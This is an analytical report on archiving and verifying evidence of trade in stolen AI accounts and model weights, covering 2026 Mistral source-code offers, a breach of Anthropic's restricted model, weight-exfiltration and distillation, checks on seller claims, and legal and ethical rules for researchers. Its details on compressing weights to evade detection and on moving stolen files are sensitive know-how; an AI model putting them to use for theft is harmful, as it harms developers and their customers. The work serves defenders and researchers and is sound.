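A crawler that visited only dark web markets would have missed all four leaks. 4chan also deletes old threads to make room for new ones, so an archivist has to copy them quickly. Keeping the weights carries legal risks, but the archivist can save the small torrent file instead. It contains a hash of every piece of the download, so the developer can compute the same hashes from its own copy and establish years later what the torrent contained.

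### Offers and breaches in 2026

In May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP spread malicious code through widely used free software packages. The code stole passwords and keys from the computers that ran it. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) reports that infected versions of its own packages were online for a few hours on 11 and 12 May. Mistral traced the problem to a developer's device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure.

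Days later, an account using TeamPCP's name offered about 450 of Mistral's internal code repositories on a hacking forum for $25,000. According to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*, the seller promised to sell to only one buyer and threatened to publish everything within a week if none came forward. The post listed file names but included no samples. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* adds that the price was negotiable and that the group invited Mistral itself to buy. Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a code management system, but said they had not reached its core repositories or research environments.

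The seller advertised an archive of about 5 gigabytes, which could hold a small model at most. Each weight normally takes up two bytes, so 5 gigabytes can hold up to 2.5 billion weights, or 10 billion if they are quantised to half a byte each. The model leaked in 2024 had about 70 billion weights and would need 35 gigabytes even at half a byte each. If the archive had contained a small model, the seller would probably have mentioned it.

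A second offer, titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code", appeared on a criminal forum on 17 September. Mistral denied any intrusion, according to *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026). *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) notes that the code closely resembled May's leak. By then Australian police had arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, as alleged core members of TeamPCP, according to *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (Mon Guide Finance, 2026). The September seller may have been another member, or anyone who had obtained the earlier files. An archive with both posts would contain two offers, probably of files from the same theft. Comparing the lists of files, or their hashes if the sellers gave any, could help establish whether there was only one theft.

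Other breaches involved access or code. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that members of a private Discord channel used a contractor's login and information from another company's data leak to gain access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had made available only to selected partners. The report does not suggest that they obtained the model's weights. A commentator named Lindner told Fortune (2026) that if such a group could get in, China must already have done so. His claim was a guess about access and is even weaker evidence of weight theft.

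A hacker also obtained source code from Suno, which makes an AI music generator. According to Nialler9, the company described the code as outdated and disputed the hacker's account of what customer data had leaked.

### Why a sale would probably stay private

Running a large stolen model takes expensive hardware, while using a stolen chatbot account takes only a browser. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so the buyer needs at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it. The buyer may also have to write software for an undocumented design. Few criminal groups can do this, and many that could would find a free open-weight model good enough. A company with the right hardware would risk a lawsuit if anyone recognised the model. With so few possible buyers, a seller can approach them directly.

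Copying also makes public sales unattractive to sellers. Unlike drugs, weights are not used up, so any buyer can resell them or give them away. Once a free copy is circulating, few people will pay for another. The seller's best strategy is probably a single expensive sale to a buyer with reasons to keep the files secret. TeamPCP promised such exclusivity for its source code, although it had to advertise to find a buyer.

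Some of the most likely thieves would never offer stolen weights for sale, because a government that steals a model for its own use has no reason to advertise it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, describes 38 ways to attack a company's weights and sets out five levels of protection, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states.

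Companies and governments can also gain some of the benefit of stolen weights through distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. The agencies also alleged that the Chinese government may have known, according to *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (IBTimes UK, 2026). Distillation does not reproduce the original weights, but it requires only model access, which is much easier to buy than stolen weights.

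Delivery would probably leave little trace on a forum. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Sending it would take about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, or about 23 days over a Tor connection running at one megabyte per second. The parties might prefer cloud storage or a hard drive handed over in person.

The size of model weights gives a developer some chance of noticing a theft, because so much data has to leave its network. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that thieves can make theft easier by compressing the weights first. File size is therefore weaker protection than it seems, and also weaker evidence about an advertisement, because an unusually small file could still hold a large model.

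### Checking an offer without taking the model

When a forum seller claims to have a company's unreleased model, an investigator's simplest check is to ask the seller for the size and hash of each file, then ask the company whether they match its records. If they do, the seller has probably seen the real files or a list of their hashes.

Programmers often keep large files outside their code repositories and leave a short "pointer" in their place. With Git LFS, a common tool for this, the pointer contains the file's SHA-256 hash and size. A thief who copied only the code could therefore quote the correct hash of weights they did not steal.

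The company can close this gap by choosing a random string and asking for a hash of the string and the file combined. Nobody can compute that hash from the old one alone. But any hash test fails if the seller has converted or quantised the weights, unless the company makes the same change to its own copy.

Asking for fragments works better with altered files. The company picks random positions in the model and the seller returns the numbers stored there. A seller who has half of the weights has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to answer ten such requests:

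0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001.

With 90 per cent of the weights, the chance is about 35 per cent, so the company should make more requests. If the seller has quantised the weights, the returned numbers will be rounded but should still be close to the originals. If the developer made small changes to each customer's copy, it may also be able to tell from fragments whose copy leaked.

A thief may retrain the model before offering it, which changes many of its weights. Weight fingerprinting looks for similarities that survive retraining. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the large tables of weights inside two models, after correcting for changes such as reordered rows. The method correctly classified all 60 pairs of related models and all 90 pairs of unrelated ones in the paper's tests. The related pairs included models that developers had heavily retrained or made smaller by removing parts.

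A perfect score on 90 unrelated pairs does not mean that false matches never happen. If the true rate were 3.3 per cent, a test on 90 pairs would still produce no false matches about 5 per cent of the time:

0.967⁹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The result rules out a rate much above 3 per cent with reasonable confidence, but not a rate of 1 per cent. By the same reasoning, the method could miss up to about 5 per cent of related pairs. It might miss more if a thief deliberately disguised a model.

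*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) calculates how likely two separately trained models would be to look as similar as the pair in question. Across all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, the test correctly identified every related pair. This suits an ownership dispute because the developer can state how likely the similarity would be by chance. But the test requires the weights of both models, and a seller is unlikely to hand them over before payment.

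When the seller offers only a chat window, the investigator has to compare answers statistically, as researchers do with paid services that hide their models. False matches are a bigger problem with stolen weights, because genuine offers are probably rare. If one offer in 100 is genuine, and the test accepts 97 per cent of genuine models and 5 per cent of fakes, only about 16 per cent of its matches will be correct.

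Even a perfect output test would not show that the seller has the files, because the seller could forward each question to the company's own service through a stolen account and return its answers. The company can check for this by searching its logs for the test questions. It could also ask the seller for internal values that its service never gives to customers. A distilled model's answers may also resemble the original's, although its weights are different.

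### What silence in an archive means

If an archive contains no offers of stolen weights, there may have been no sales, the sellers may have dealt privately, or the crawlers may have missed the advertisements. If sellers advertise a fifth of all sales where archivists look, and crawls save 54 per cent of those advertisements (the coverage of the Hansa crawls), the archive would hold advertisements for about 11 per cent of sales. Finding none would therefore be weak evidence that no sales took place. The fifth is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real share.

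The chance that the archive contains a trace of any one sale is

0.20 × 0.54 = 0.108.

The chance of missing it is therefore 0.892. If there were three separate sales, the archive would miss all of them with a probability of

0.892³ ≈ 0.71, or 71 per cent.

The result depends much more on the share of sales that sellers advertise than on the quality of the crawls.

| Share of sales advertised | Chance of missing all three sales if crawls save 54% of advertisements | Chance of missing all three if crawls save every advertisement |
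|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 86% |
| 20% | 71% | 51% |
| 50% | 39% | 13% |
| 100% | 10% | 0% |

If sellers advertise a fifth of their sales of stolen weights, even a perfect archive would miss all of three sales about half the time. The chance of missing every sale would fall below 5 per cent only if there were at least 14 sales.

Silence is still slight evidence against a trade. Suppose that an analyst initially sees a 10 per cent chance that three sales took place and a 90 per cent chance that none did. After finding nothing in the archive, the analyst should lower the 10 per cent to

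(0.10 × 0.71) ÷ (0.10 × 0.71 + 0.90) ≈ 0.073,

or about 7 per cent.

The 54 per cent figure is probably too low for a famous company's model. Hackread reported the Mistral offer within hours of the post, and other outlets followed. A record would therefore have survived even without a crawl. An offer on a closed-access forum might not get that coverage. The calculation also assumes that the three sales are independent. If one cautious seller made all three in private, the chance of missing them all would be close to the 89 per cent chance of missing one.

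### Duties to report stolen weights

A developer that discovers a theft of its model weights may have to report it to the authorities, even if nobody advertises the weights. California and the European Union have different rules on what developers must report.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition includes the theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, though other parts could cover a theft that led to a catastrophe. A company that lost its weights with no known harm would apparently have no duty to report under this law. The largest developers must also publish how they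 protect unreleased weights, but this doesn't give outsiders a record of failures.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is broader. It lists the exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories promise to send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of learning of such a breach. They also promise updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Mistral signed the code, but Meta refused.

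These reports could be much better evidence than an archived advertisement, because the developer can compare files and examine its own logs. But researchers can't normally read them. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. The AI Office must also protect confidential information. So an outsider may be unable to tell whether a company reported a theft or had none to report.

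The reporting duties also depend on the company noticing the theft, but an archive can contain an offer the company doesn't know about. If an archivist sends a signatory a saved advertisement containing a correct fragment of that company's weights, the company can confirm the theft and then has five days to report it.

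## The law on collecting, buying and holding the evidence

An archivist who saves a fragment of stolen weights may help the company they were taken from, but also holds part of a stolen file. The legal risk depends on the country and on whether the archivist reads an open forum, joins one under a false name, crawls it against its rules, buys something, or stores the material collected.

The most detailed official advice is the US Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020). It covers only federal criminal law and leaves out drug forums. Its treatment of passwords and trade secrets gives a fair idea of how prosecutors would see AI keys and model weights, which it does not mention.

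### Reading an open forum

The Justice Department sees "practically no risk" of federal prosecution for someone who reads and saves openly posted messages without contacting anyone. This assumes the person has a legitimate purpose and gets in by a route the operator allows. Exploiting a software flaw to get in could break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, and secretly intercepting members' messages could break the Wiretap Act.

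Reading a drug market carries little more risk, because its pages only describe the drugs. The main danger is other material on the same site. US law forbids knowingly accessing child abuse images, and Wilson and colleagues note that downloading terrorist content can also be a crime. They advise researchers to arrange protection with their institution first.

A page may contain the AI access being traded, because a post can show a complete, working API key. Reading that post is no more illegal than reading any other. Trying the key is a separate act, because it means using someone else's account without permission.

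A page offering model weights would normally contain only a link or a torrent file. Reading the link copies nothing, but following it might download a stolen model.

### Joining under a false name

According to the Department of Justice, using an invented identity does not by itself break federal law, as long as the user does not commit fraud with it. Using a real person's identity without permission can cause legal trouble, and posing as a federal official is a crime. Logging in with a stolen password is also a crime in many cases.

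The risk grows once the researcher starts talking to members. Asking how sellers usually deliver AI accounts is fairly safe, but offering to pay anyone who can get 50 keys out of a particular company looks like soliciting a theft. It could expose the researcher to prosecution even if the researcher wanted to see who replied.

Some forums make applicants prove they are criminals by supplying malware or stolen data. On a forum that trades in AI access, the proof might be a working API key. The Department advises against giving members any accurate information that could help them commit a crime.

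Otherwise lawful help can count as aiding and abetting if the helper knows about the crime and intends to further it. An analyst who helped a member set up a relay, knowing it would run on stolen keys, could be liable for the fraud. The same applies to helping someone run a stolen model. A person can be liable for conspiracy even if the agreed crime never happens.

The Department also warns that federal investigators may not be able to tell a researcher from a criminal. It recommends written rules for staff, early contact with the FBI or the Secret Service, and records of everything staff do on the forum. Records made at the time are much more convincing than an explanation given after an arrest.

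### Crawling against the rules

In 2020 the Department thought that visiting a forum in breach of the forum's policies might raise questions under the CFAA. The law has since become more favourable to crawling. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police officer who had used a valid login to look up a number plate in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that a user "exceeds authorized access" by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and that using permitted parts for a forbidden purpose does not count. The Court did not decide whether written rules alone can put part of a computer off limits.

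Under the Justice Department's May 2022 charging policy, federal prosecutors should not bring a Computer Fraud and Abuse Act case merely because someone breached a site's terms. The limits on access must be set by the computer's code or configuration. Prosecutors should also not charge good-faith security research, which the policy defines as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw. Copying a forum to count advertisements for AI accounts does not fit that definition well, so the rule on terms of service helps an archivist more. Neither rule binds state prosecutors or prevents a private lawsuit.

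A researcher who opens a new account after a forum has banned the old one faces more legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. CAPTCHAs are harder to classify, because a court could see them either as a technical barrier or as a nuisance that any visitor may get past.

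The operator of a drug market is unlikely to sue, since that would mean appearing in court. But much of the AI trade takes place on lawful platforms such as GitHub, Telegram and Taobao, which can sue researchers or close their accounts. hiQ Labs, which copied public LinkedIn profiles, won an early ruling that the copying probably did not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In 2022, however, a court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

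A crawler that saves every linked file could download stolen weights while nobody is watching. The operator should block large files and known download services, and log each link the crawler skips.

### Making a test purchase

A private person who orders drugs to test them normally commits an offence by possessing them, however good the reason. Laboratories need official permission, such as registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration in the United States or a Home Office licence in the UK. The law on stolen data depends much more on intent. The Department of Justice says federal prosecutors have not typically charged people who merely tried to buy back their own stolen data.

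In the Department's analysis, the risk depends on whose data it is, what kind it is and who is selling it. Whose data it is can be hard to answer for AI access, because a stolen API key affects both the customer who pays the bills and the AI company that runs the model. A security firm working for the customer can buy the key with the customer's permission. The AI company can permit tests of its own service, but it cannot consent to spending a customer's money. Someone who buys access through a relay has no way to ask the owners of the accounts behind it for permission.

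The access-device statute (18 U.S.C. 1029) was written largely with payment cards in mind, but it covers codes and other "means of account access" that can be used to obtain services, which is broad enough to include an API key. Possessing 15 or more stolen devices is an offence if the holder intends to defraud someone. The free batch of logs that Okta examined contained 24 working API keys, which is above that threshold, but Okta had no intent to defraud. A cancelled key is harmless but still covered, because the statute's definition includes revoked and expired devices.

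Buying a key is therefore less risky than using it. A researcher who sends even one question to test the key accesses an account without the owner's permission, though the question costs the victim only a fraction of a cent. Giving the key to the provider is safer, because the provider can check it without making a request.

The Justice Department considers buying malware generally lawful if the buyer has no criminal intent, except for certain interception tools and purchases from prohibited sellers. Buying a criminal chatbot that is a wrapper around an open-weight model should be even less risky. But if the chatbot secretly runs on stolen API keys, the victim is billed for every test prompt.

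The trade-secret statute (18 U.S.C. 1832) is the greatest legal risk for someone buying weights. It covers receiving, buying or possessing a trade secret knowing it was stolen. Prosecutors must also prove that the buyer intended to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. An investigator who buys a file only to return it to the developer lacks that intent. A security company that studies the model and sells a report about it is in a weaker position. An attempt is also an offence, so a buyer with the necessary intent could be guilty even if the "stolen weights" are fake.

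The US Treasury can impose civil penalties on someone who buys from a seller under US sanctions, even if the buyer did not know, or had no way to learn, that the seller was sanctioned. Criminal liability requires a wilful violation. The Treasury's sanctions list includes some cryptocurrency addresses, so a buyer can at least check the payment address first.

A lawful purchase may still be a bad idea. The seller may deliver nothing, sell more copies, spend the money on further crimes or send a file containing malware. Model weights can carry malware too, because some common model formats can run code when loaded. If Mistral had bought back its source code, it could not have known whether the hackers had kept copies.

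### Storing what the crawler saved

If a buyer discovers other people's data in a purchase, the Department of Justice advises them to isolate it, stop looking at it and promptly contact the police or the owner. The buyer must not ask for anything in return. A researcher who offers to return a company's keys if it signs a consulting contract, for example, could appear to be extorting money.

That advice concerns accidental discoveries, but anyone who regularly crawls forums for AI accounts should expect to collect working credentials and needs a procedure for handling them before the first crawl. A program can search each new capture for text that matches the known formats of API keys and session tokens. It should search the whole web archive file, because the same key may appear in the visible text, a link and the page's code. Someone also has to check the screenshots for credentials.

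Redaction means replacing most of the secret in the copy that researchers use. Keeping the first few characters may show which company issued it, and keeping the last four can help the owner find it. But redaction changes the file and so its hash, which is a problem if the page later becomes evidence. The archivist can keep an encrypted original that only one or two named people can open, and record the hashes of both versions. If the capture is unlikely to be used in court, deleting the original secret is safer.

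A hash of the key can replace the key itself in the research data. The provider can compute the hashes of its own keys and look for a match, while a thief who copies the research data gets nothing usable. This works only for long random secrets. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters, and a computer that tests ten billion hashes a second could try them all in

26⁸ ÷ 10,000,000,000 ≈ 21 seconds.

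A random key of 40 letters and digits has about 5 × 10⁷¹ possible values, far too many for anyone to recover the key from its hash by guessing. Passwords can often be recovered this way, so an archive needs to delete any it finds in infostealer logs or replace each with a hash that also depends on a secret held elsewhere.

Reporting a key to its provider is usually straightforward. GitHub already scans public code for keys that programmers have published by accident, and automatically alerts the companies that issued many of them. The archivist should send the provider the key, where and when it was found, and the hash of the saved page through a secure channel. Police may prefer to leave a key active temporarily to see who uses it. But every hour of delay costs the customer money, so the archivist should report the key promptly and let the police and the provider decide when to disable it.

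To document trade in stolen weights, the advertisement and any hashes or torrent file are usually enough. Keeping a full copy of the weights would add copyright and trade-secret risks and make the archive a target for thieves. The table compares how the law, mainly US federal law, treats each type of good.

| Act | Drugs | AI access | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an open forum | Low risk | Low risk, but the page may show a working key | Low risk if the reader does not follow download links |
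| Joining under a false name | Usually lawful with an invented identity | The same, but supplying a key to gain entry may be a crime | The same, but supplying stolen files may be a crime |
| Crawling against the rules | Criminal risk depends on how the crawler gets in; a lawsuit is unlikely | Lawful platforms may sue, and the crawler may collect keys | The crawler may download a stolen model unless someone blocks large files |
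| Making a test purchase | Normally an offence without official permission | Depends on intent and the owner's permission; using the access adds risk | Knowing purchase can be an offence if the buyer means to benefit at the owner's expense |
| Storing the result | Pages are safe to keep; samples need a licensed laboratory | Redact keys, report them and restrict access to originals | Keep hashes and the advertisement, not the files |

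### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence for people to access a program or data when they know they lack permission. The operator of an open forum invites people to read it, but it is less clear whether the operator has agreed to access by a crawler that the rules forbid, or by a member who lied about who they were. The Act has no general defence for researchers.

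It is a separate offence to supply data believing that someone is likely to use it for unauthorised access. An archivist who published a forum dataset with working API keys still in it could face this charge, so redaction protects the archivist as well as the victims. British law has no general equivalent of the American trade-secret offence, but the National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to obtain or keep a trade secret without authority when the conduct is connected to a foreign power. This could apply to stolen weights.

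Campaigners have asked for a research defence since 2020. In December 2025, security minister Dan Jarvis said the government was considering one for people who "spot and share vulnerabilities", Computer Weekly reported. In February 2026, an MP asked whether it would cover threat intelligence, which includes watching criminal forums. Jarvis referred to a continuing review in his reply, which is recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026). MPs also debated amendments to another bill that month, but the sponsors withdrew them after ministers gave assurances, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*.

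The UK government announced the reform in the King's Speech of May 2026. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports, based on people briefed by officials, that the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop when they found a flaw, without confirming it was real. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify. About 300 people hold it, or 0.4 per cent of the sector's workforce of nearly 70,000.

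Those 300 would not benefit when copying a criminal forum, because that is not scanning for flaws. Accessing attackers' systems would remain a crime. One researcher who had entered a criminal's network told The Record that a senior police officer had said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Such assurances may well be accurate, but they are not enough for an employer to insure its staff.

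The government reportedly fears that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have not reported trouble prosecuting hackers. The Home Office says it is still refining the proposal, which should form part of a National Security Bill. Poireault (2026), in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*, reports that a police official expects other parts of the reform in late 2027 or early 2028. The defence is therefore unlikely to arrive much sooner.

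Portugal adopted a defence in December 2025, when it changed its cybercrime law to implement EU security rules. It protects people who look for security flaws in the public interest, report them at once to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and delete the data within ten days of a fix. They may not steal passwords, trick staff or seek a profit beyond their normal pay. The Portuguese law and the British plan both protect people who find flaws in legitimate systems. Archiving criminal markets is different work, so an archivist has to rely on having permission to enter, a lawful purpose or prosecutors deciding not to bring charges.

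### Data protection and alleged crimes

Data protection law applies when an archivist in the EU or the UK records information about people who can be identified. Usernames can identify people, especially when the archive also contains email addresses, payment details or years of posts. Under Article 10 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a private organisation may process data about criminal convictions and offences only if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Two universities in different EU countries may therefore need different legal grounds for copying the same forum.

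The UK GDPR has the same restriction, and UK law extends it to alleged offences. It would therefore cover a thread in which members accuse a seller of offering stolen AI accounts, even if nobody has investigated the seller. British researchers can rely on a condition for scientific research in the public interest. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 confirms that commercial work can count as scientific research. This may help security companies, but they must still show that their research is in the public interest.

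Under the research rules, researchers can keep personal data for longer than other organisations can, and need not notify every forum member if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. They can also refuse a request to delete data if the deletion would seriously damage the research. In return, they must limit the data they collect and pseudonymise it where possible.

The main limit in the UK is that researchers may not use the research condition to take measures or decisions about a particular person, except in approved medical research. An archivist can rely on the condition to count sellers, but needs another legal ground to compile a file on one seller for the police, such as the condition for preventing or detecting unlawful acts. A university that wants to use its archive for both statistics and prosecutions should decide which legal grounds it will rely on before it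 starts collecting.

In Britain, it can also be an offence to knowingly obtain or keep personal data, including data in a stolen database, without the consent of the organisation responsible for it. There are defences for detecting crime, acting in the public interest and academic publication. But a researcher who needs only a count of tokens would find it harder to argue that keeping a complete batch of infostealer logs was necessary.

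### AI companies' terms and safe harbours

AI companies generally forbid customers to share their login details, and OpenAI's business terms forbid buying or selling API keys. A researcher who buys a stolen Claude or ChatGPT account may therefore break a contract as well as the law, and could lose the legitimate account they use to get official answers for comparison.

OpenAI and Anthropic promise in their disclosure policies not to take legal action over good-faith security research that stays within the policies' limits. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt. These promises help people who test a company's model with permission, but they don't cover stolen accounts, because the company cannot waive the rights of the customer who owns the account or stop a prosecutor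 from bringing charges.

A researcher could ask the provider for written permission before buying anything. The permission should name the researcher's accounts, set a spending limit and say whether the researcher may send test prompts through the purchased access. If the access turns out to belong to a customer, the testing should stop until the provider has reached that customer. If a relay uses a changing pool of accounts, the provider may be better placed to buy the access itself and watch its own logs.

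### What police can do

With the right authorisation, police can do many things that researchers must avoid. Since December 2016, American judges have been able to issue warrants to search computers remotely when Tor or a similar tool hides their location. British police can seek warrants to interfere with equipment. Authorised undercover officers can buy drugs or stolen keys and, within limits, take part in crimes to keep their cover.

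Officers may not create the crime they are investigating. An officer can accept a seller's existing offer of 40 API keys, but should not pester someone into stealing them. If an officer does, an American defendant could claim entrapment, and an English court could halt the prosecution.

Ordinary warrants work poorly when the forum, the AI company and the suspect are in different countries. Since 18 August 2026, authorities in EU countries other than Denmark have been able to send a European Production Order directly to a service provider's representative in another member state. The provider must hand over the data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency, wherever it stores them. A separate order can require it to preserve data for 60 days, which matters when a company deletes its logs quickly.

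A prosecutor can order basic subscriber details for any offence. Orders for messages and most traffic records need a judge's approval and normally an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, though some computer crimes and payment frauds qualify whatever the maximum sentence. The rules cover communication services and services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. A messaging app or a cloud host clearly qualifies. An AI company that keeps its users' chat histories may argue that storage is not a defining feature of its service, and the courts will have to decide.

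British police are also seeking Cybercrime Risk Orders, which would let authorities restrict a suspect's activities before they had enough evidence to prosecute. Poireault reports on Owen Flowers and Thalha Jubair, who were each sentenced to five and a half years in prison in July 2026 for hacking London's transport authority. Flowers was 17 when police arrested him, and he broke his bail conditions twice. Adam Pilton, a security consultant, doubts the orders would work, because skilled hackers could deceive most of the officers monitoring them.

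EU law requires police forces to set time limits for deleting personal data or for reviewing whether they still need it. Europol may hold a large dataset for 18 months, or up to three years in justified cases, while it works out which people in it are suspects, victims or witnesses. A seized forum with millions of accounts is a difficult case because most members may only have read it.

The law also sets minimum retention periods. In England and Wales, police must keep relevant material until the case ends. After a conviction, they must keep it at least until the offender leaves custody, or for at least six months if there is no custodial sentence. A force that deleted a seized database too early might destroy evidence that the defence needs.

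American law is less settled. In 2003 army investigators copied the hard drives of Stavros Ganias, an accountant, to look for evidence about two of his clients. They kept everything, and in 2006 the government got a new warrant to search the copies for evidence against Ganias himself. An appeals court first ruled that keeping the unrelated files for so long was unconstitutional. In 2016 the full court upheld his conviction because the investigators had acted in good faith, without deciding whether they should have deleted the files. The same dispute could arise if police seized a drug market's server and searched it years later for sellers of AI accounts.

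### Consent, harm and publication

Research on people normally requires their informed consent, but researchers who crawl a forum cannot get it from thousands of anonymous forum members. Wilson and colleagues list accepted exceptions, including studies where getting consent is impractical, where nobody can identify the subjects, or where the risk is minimal. Researchers also argue that public posts are open to anyone. But members may regard their forum as private even when outsiders can read it. If they feel watched, they may move to closed groups, which would change the community being studied.

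Practicality is the strongest of these arguments. If researchers had to ask every seller for consent, they could study only those who agreed, and fraudsters would be the most likely to refuse. The argument is weaker for private messages in a leaked database, because the senders did not post them publicly. It is weakest for victims, whose names and passwords reached the forum against their will. Researchers can study most questions about sellers without reading that material.

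*The Art of Cybercrime Community Research* (Hughes, Pastrana and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 99 articles and found that about 83 per cent mentioned neither approval by an ethics board nor an exemption, though some of the teams may have had approval without reporting it. About 19 per cent of the articles used leaked data.

One possible harm is that a member goes to prison because of the research, though some people would call that a benefit. A researcher who promises an ethics board to study a community without identifying anyone, and then passes names to the police, has deceived the board. A researcher could also wrongly match two pseudonyms and lead the police to an innocent person. Wilson and colleagues recommend deciding what to report before collection begins. They mention a common rule that researchers should report serious crimes that may harm innocent people, but say researchers rarely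 follow it.

This dilemma is easier with a stolen API key, because the archivist can report the key without accusing anyone and the provider can cancel it to protect the customer. Reporting the seller is a separate decision that needs better evidence. With stolen weights, the archivist can likewise send the developer the hashes from an advertisement without trying to identify who posted it.

Publishing creates a conflict between protecting people and letting others check the work. If an article names a forum and quotes a post exactly, a reader can often find the post's author with a search engine. Removing names may not be enough. Wilson and colleagues cite a case in which researchers identified people in an anonymised set of Netflix ratings by comparing it with public reviews on a film site. But the disputed study of Silk Road 2 showed that an error can go uncorrected for a long time when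 nobody else has the data. As a compromise, the article can disguise the forum while approved researchers check the original posts under a licence.

Describing a trade in detail can also advertise it. A report that names the cheapest relay may send it customers, and one that explains how a test exposed a fake model helps sellers hide the next one. Researchers can reduce both effects by leaving out addresses, alerting the affected companies before publication and giving price ranges for groups of sellers. They should still describe their method in enough detail for others to judge it, because accusing even a disreputable seller of fraud requires evidence that readers don't have to take on trust.

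## Who holds the archives and what AI companies' records add

Archives are commonly kept in one of four ways. Some collectors license forum data to approved researchers, others publish everything, security companies sell access to what they gather, and police keep what they seize.

| | Who may use it | Who pays | Who can check published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone | The collector, often in unpaid time | Anyone |
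| Academic licence | Researchers at approved institutions | Research grants | Other licence holders |
| Commercial collection | The company and its customers | The customers | Usually only the company |
| Police holdings | Investigators, prosecutors and a few invited academics | Taxpayers | Almost nobody, apart from the defence in a trial |

### Public release and academic licences

*'DNM Archives' directory*, a bibliography on Branwen's website, lists about 90 dated papers and theses from 2016 to 2026 in connection with the free public archive. Their subjects include drug prices, vendors' careers, counterfeit goods, the effect of market closures on street crime, and programs that recognise a vendor by writing style. Some of these works probably did not depend on the archive. The list does not show how each one used it, and Bradley's thesis, for example, relied on data from British police.

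The collection ends in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT launched, so it contains nothing about the sale of chatbot accounts. Branwen had no duty to continue and no institution to take over the work.

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has kept collecting forum posts, and its CrimeBB dataset held more than 129 million from 40 forums by 2025. *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre* (Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton, 2025) assesses what the Centre has achieved by licensing its data. The review found 203 relevant publications. Of these, 131 used the data, including 51 by researchers outside the Centre. The licences cover 473 scholars at 109 institutions in 31 countries.

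The Centre shares new data before analysing it. Its founding director said that many academics keep a dataset to themselves until they publish, and that "in cybercrime, two-year-old data is not as much use". This policy suits research on AI accounts, because offers may be out of date within days. The Centre has also followed sellers into chat apps, and its newer CrimeCC dataset holds 14 million messages from 1,521 cybercrime channels.

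Licensing paperwork delayed some researchers, and many social scientists then found the raw database files hard to set up. The Centre built a search tool, PostCog, to solve the setup problem, but some users did not know it existed. Applicants also had trouble finding out what a dataset contained before they requested it. Researchers had requested CrimeCC 84 times but published only five works with it, or one for every 17 requests, compared with one for every five for CrimeBB. Much of the difference may be because CrimeCC is newer, so projects that use it have had less time to reach publication.

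The barriers may be worse than the review suggests, because people who had given up on the data were probably less likely to answer the survey. The Centre sent 452 invitations, 74 of which bounced, and received 44 completed responses, or about 12 per cent of the invitations that arrived.

Licence holders can repeat each other's analyses because they work from the same posts, though they also share any gaps in the crawl.

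### Commercial collections and police servers

Security companies often have access to closed forums that universities lack, and they sell what they learn as reports and alerts. Their public reports contain selected findings. For instance, outsiders cannot check Okta's count of AI session tokens in its batch of infostealer logs without obtaining the victims' stolen data. Pankow and colleagues note that some academics work with data from companies or police under non-disclosure agreements, and warn that this raises problems of consent, legality and reproducibility.

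Police data can be even harder to check. Cuevas and colleagues did all their work on the Hansa database at Dutch police premises. The *Artifact Appendix* to their study explains that they never stored or owned the data, and that Dutch privacy law on police records prevents its release. They published their own crawls and the code for their simulated markets, so other researchers can rerun the simulations. But without the police records, other researchers cannot recalculate the finding that the real crawls captured about 54 per cent of Hansa, one of the few measured figures for the completeness of a dark web archive.

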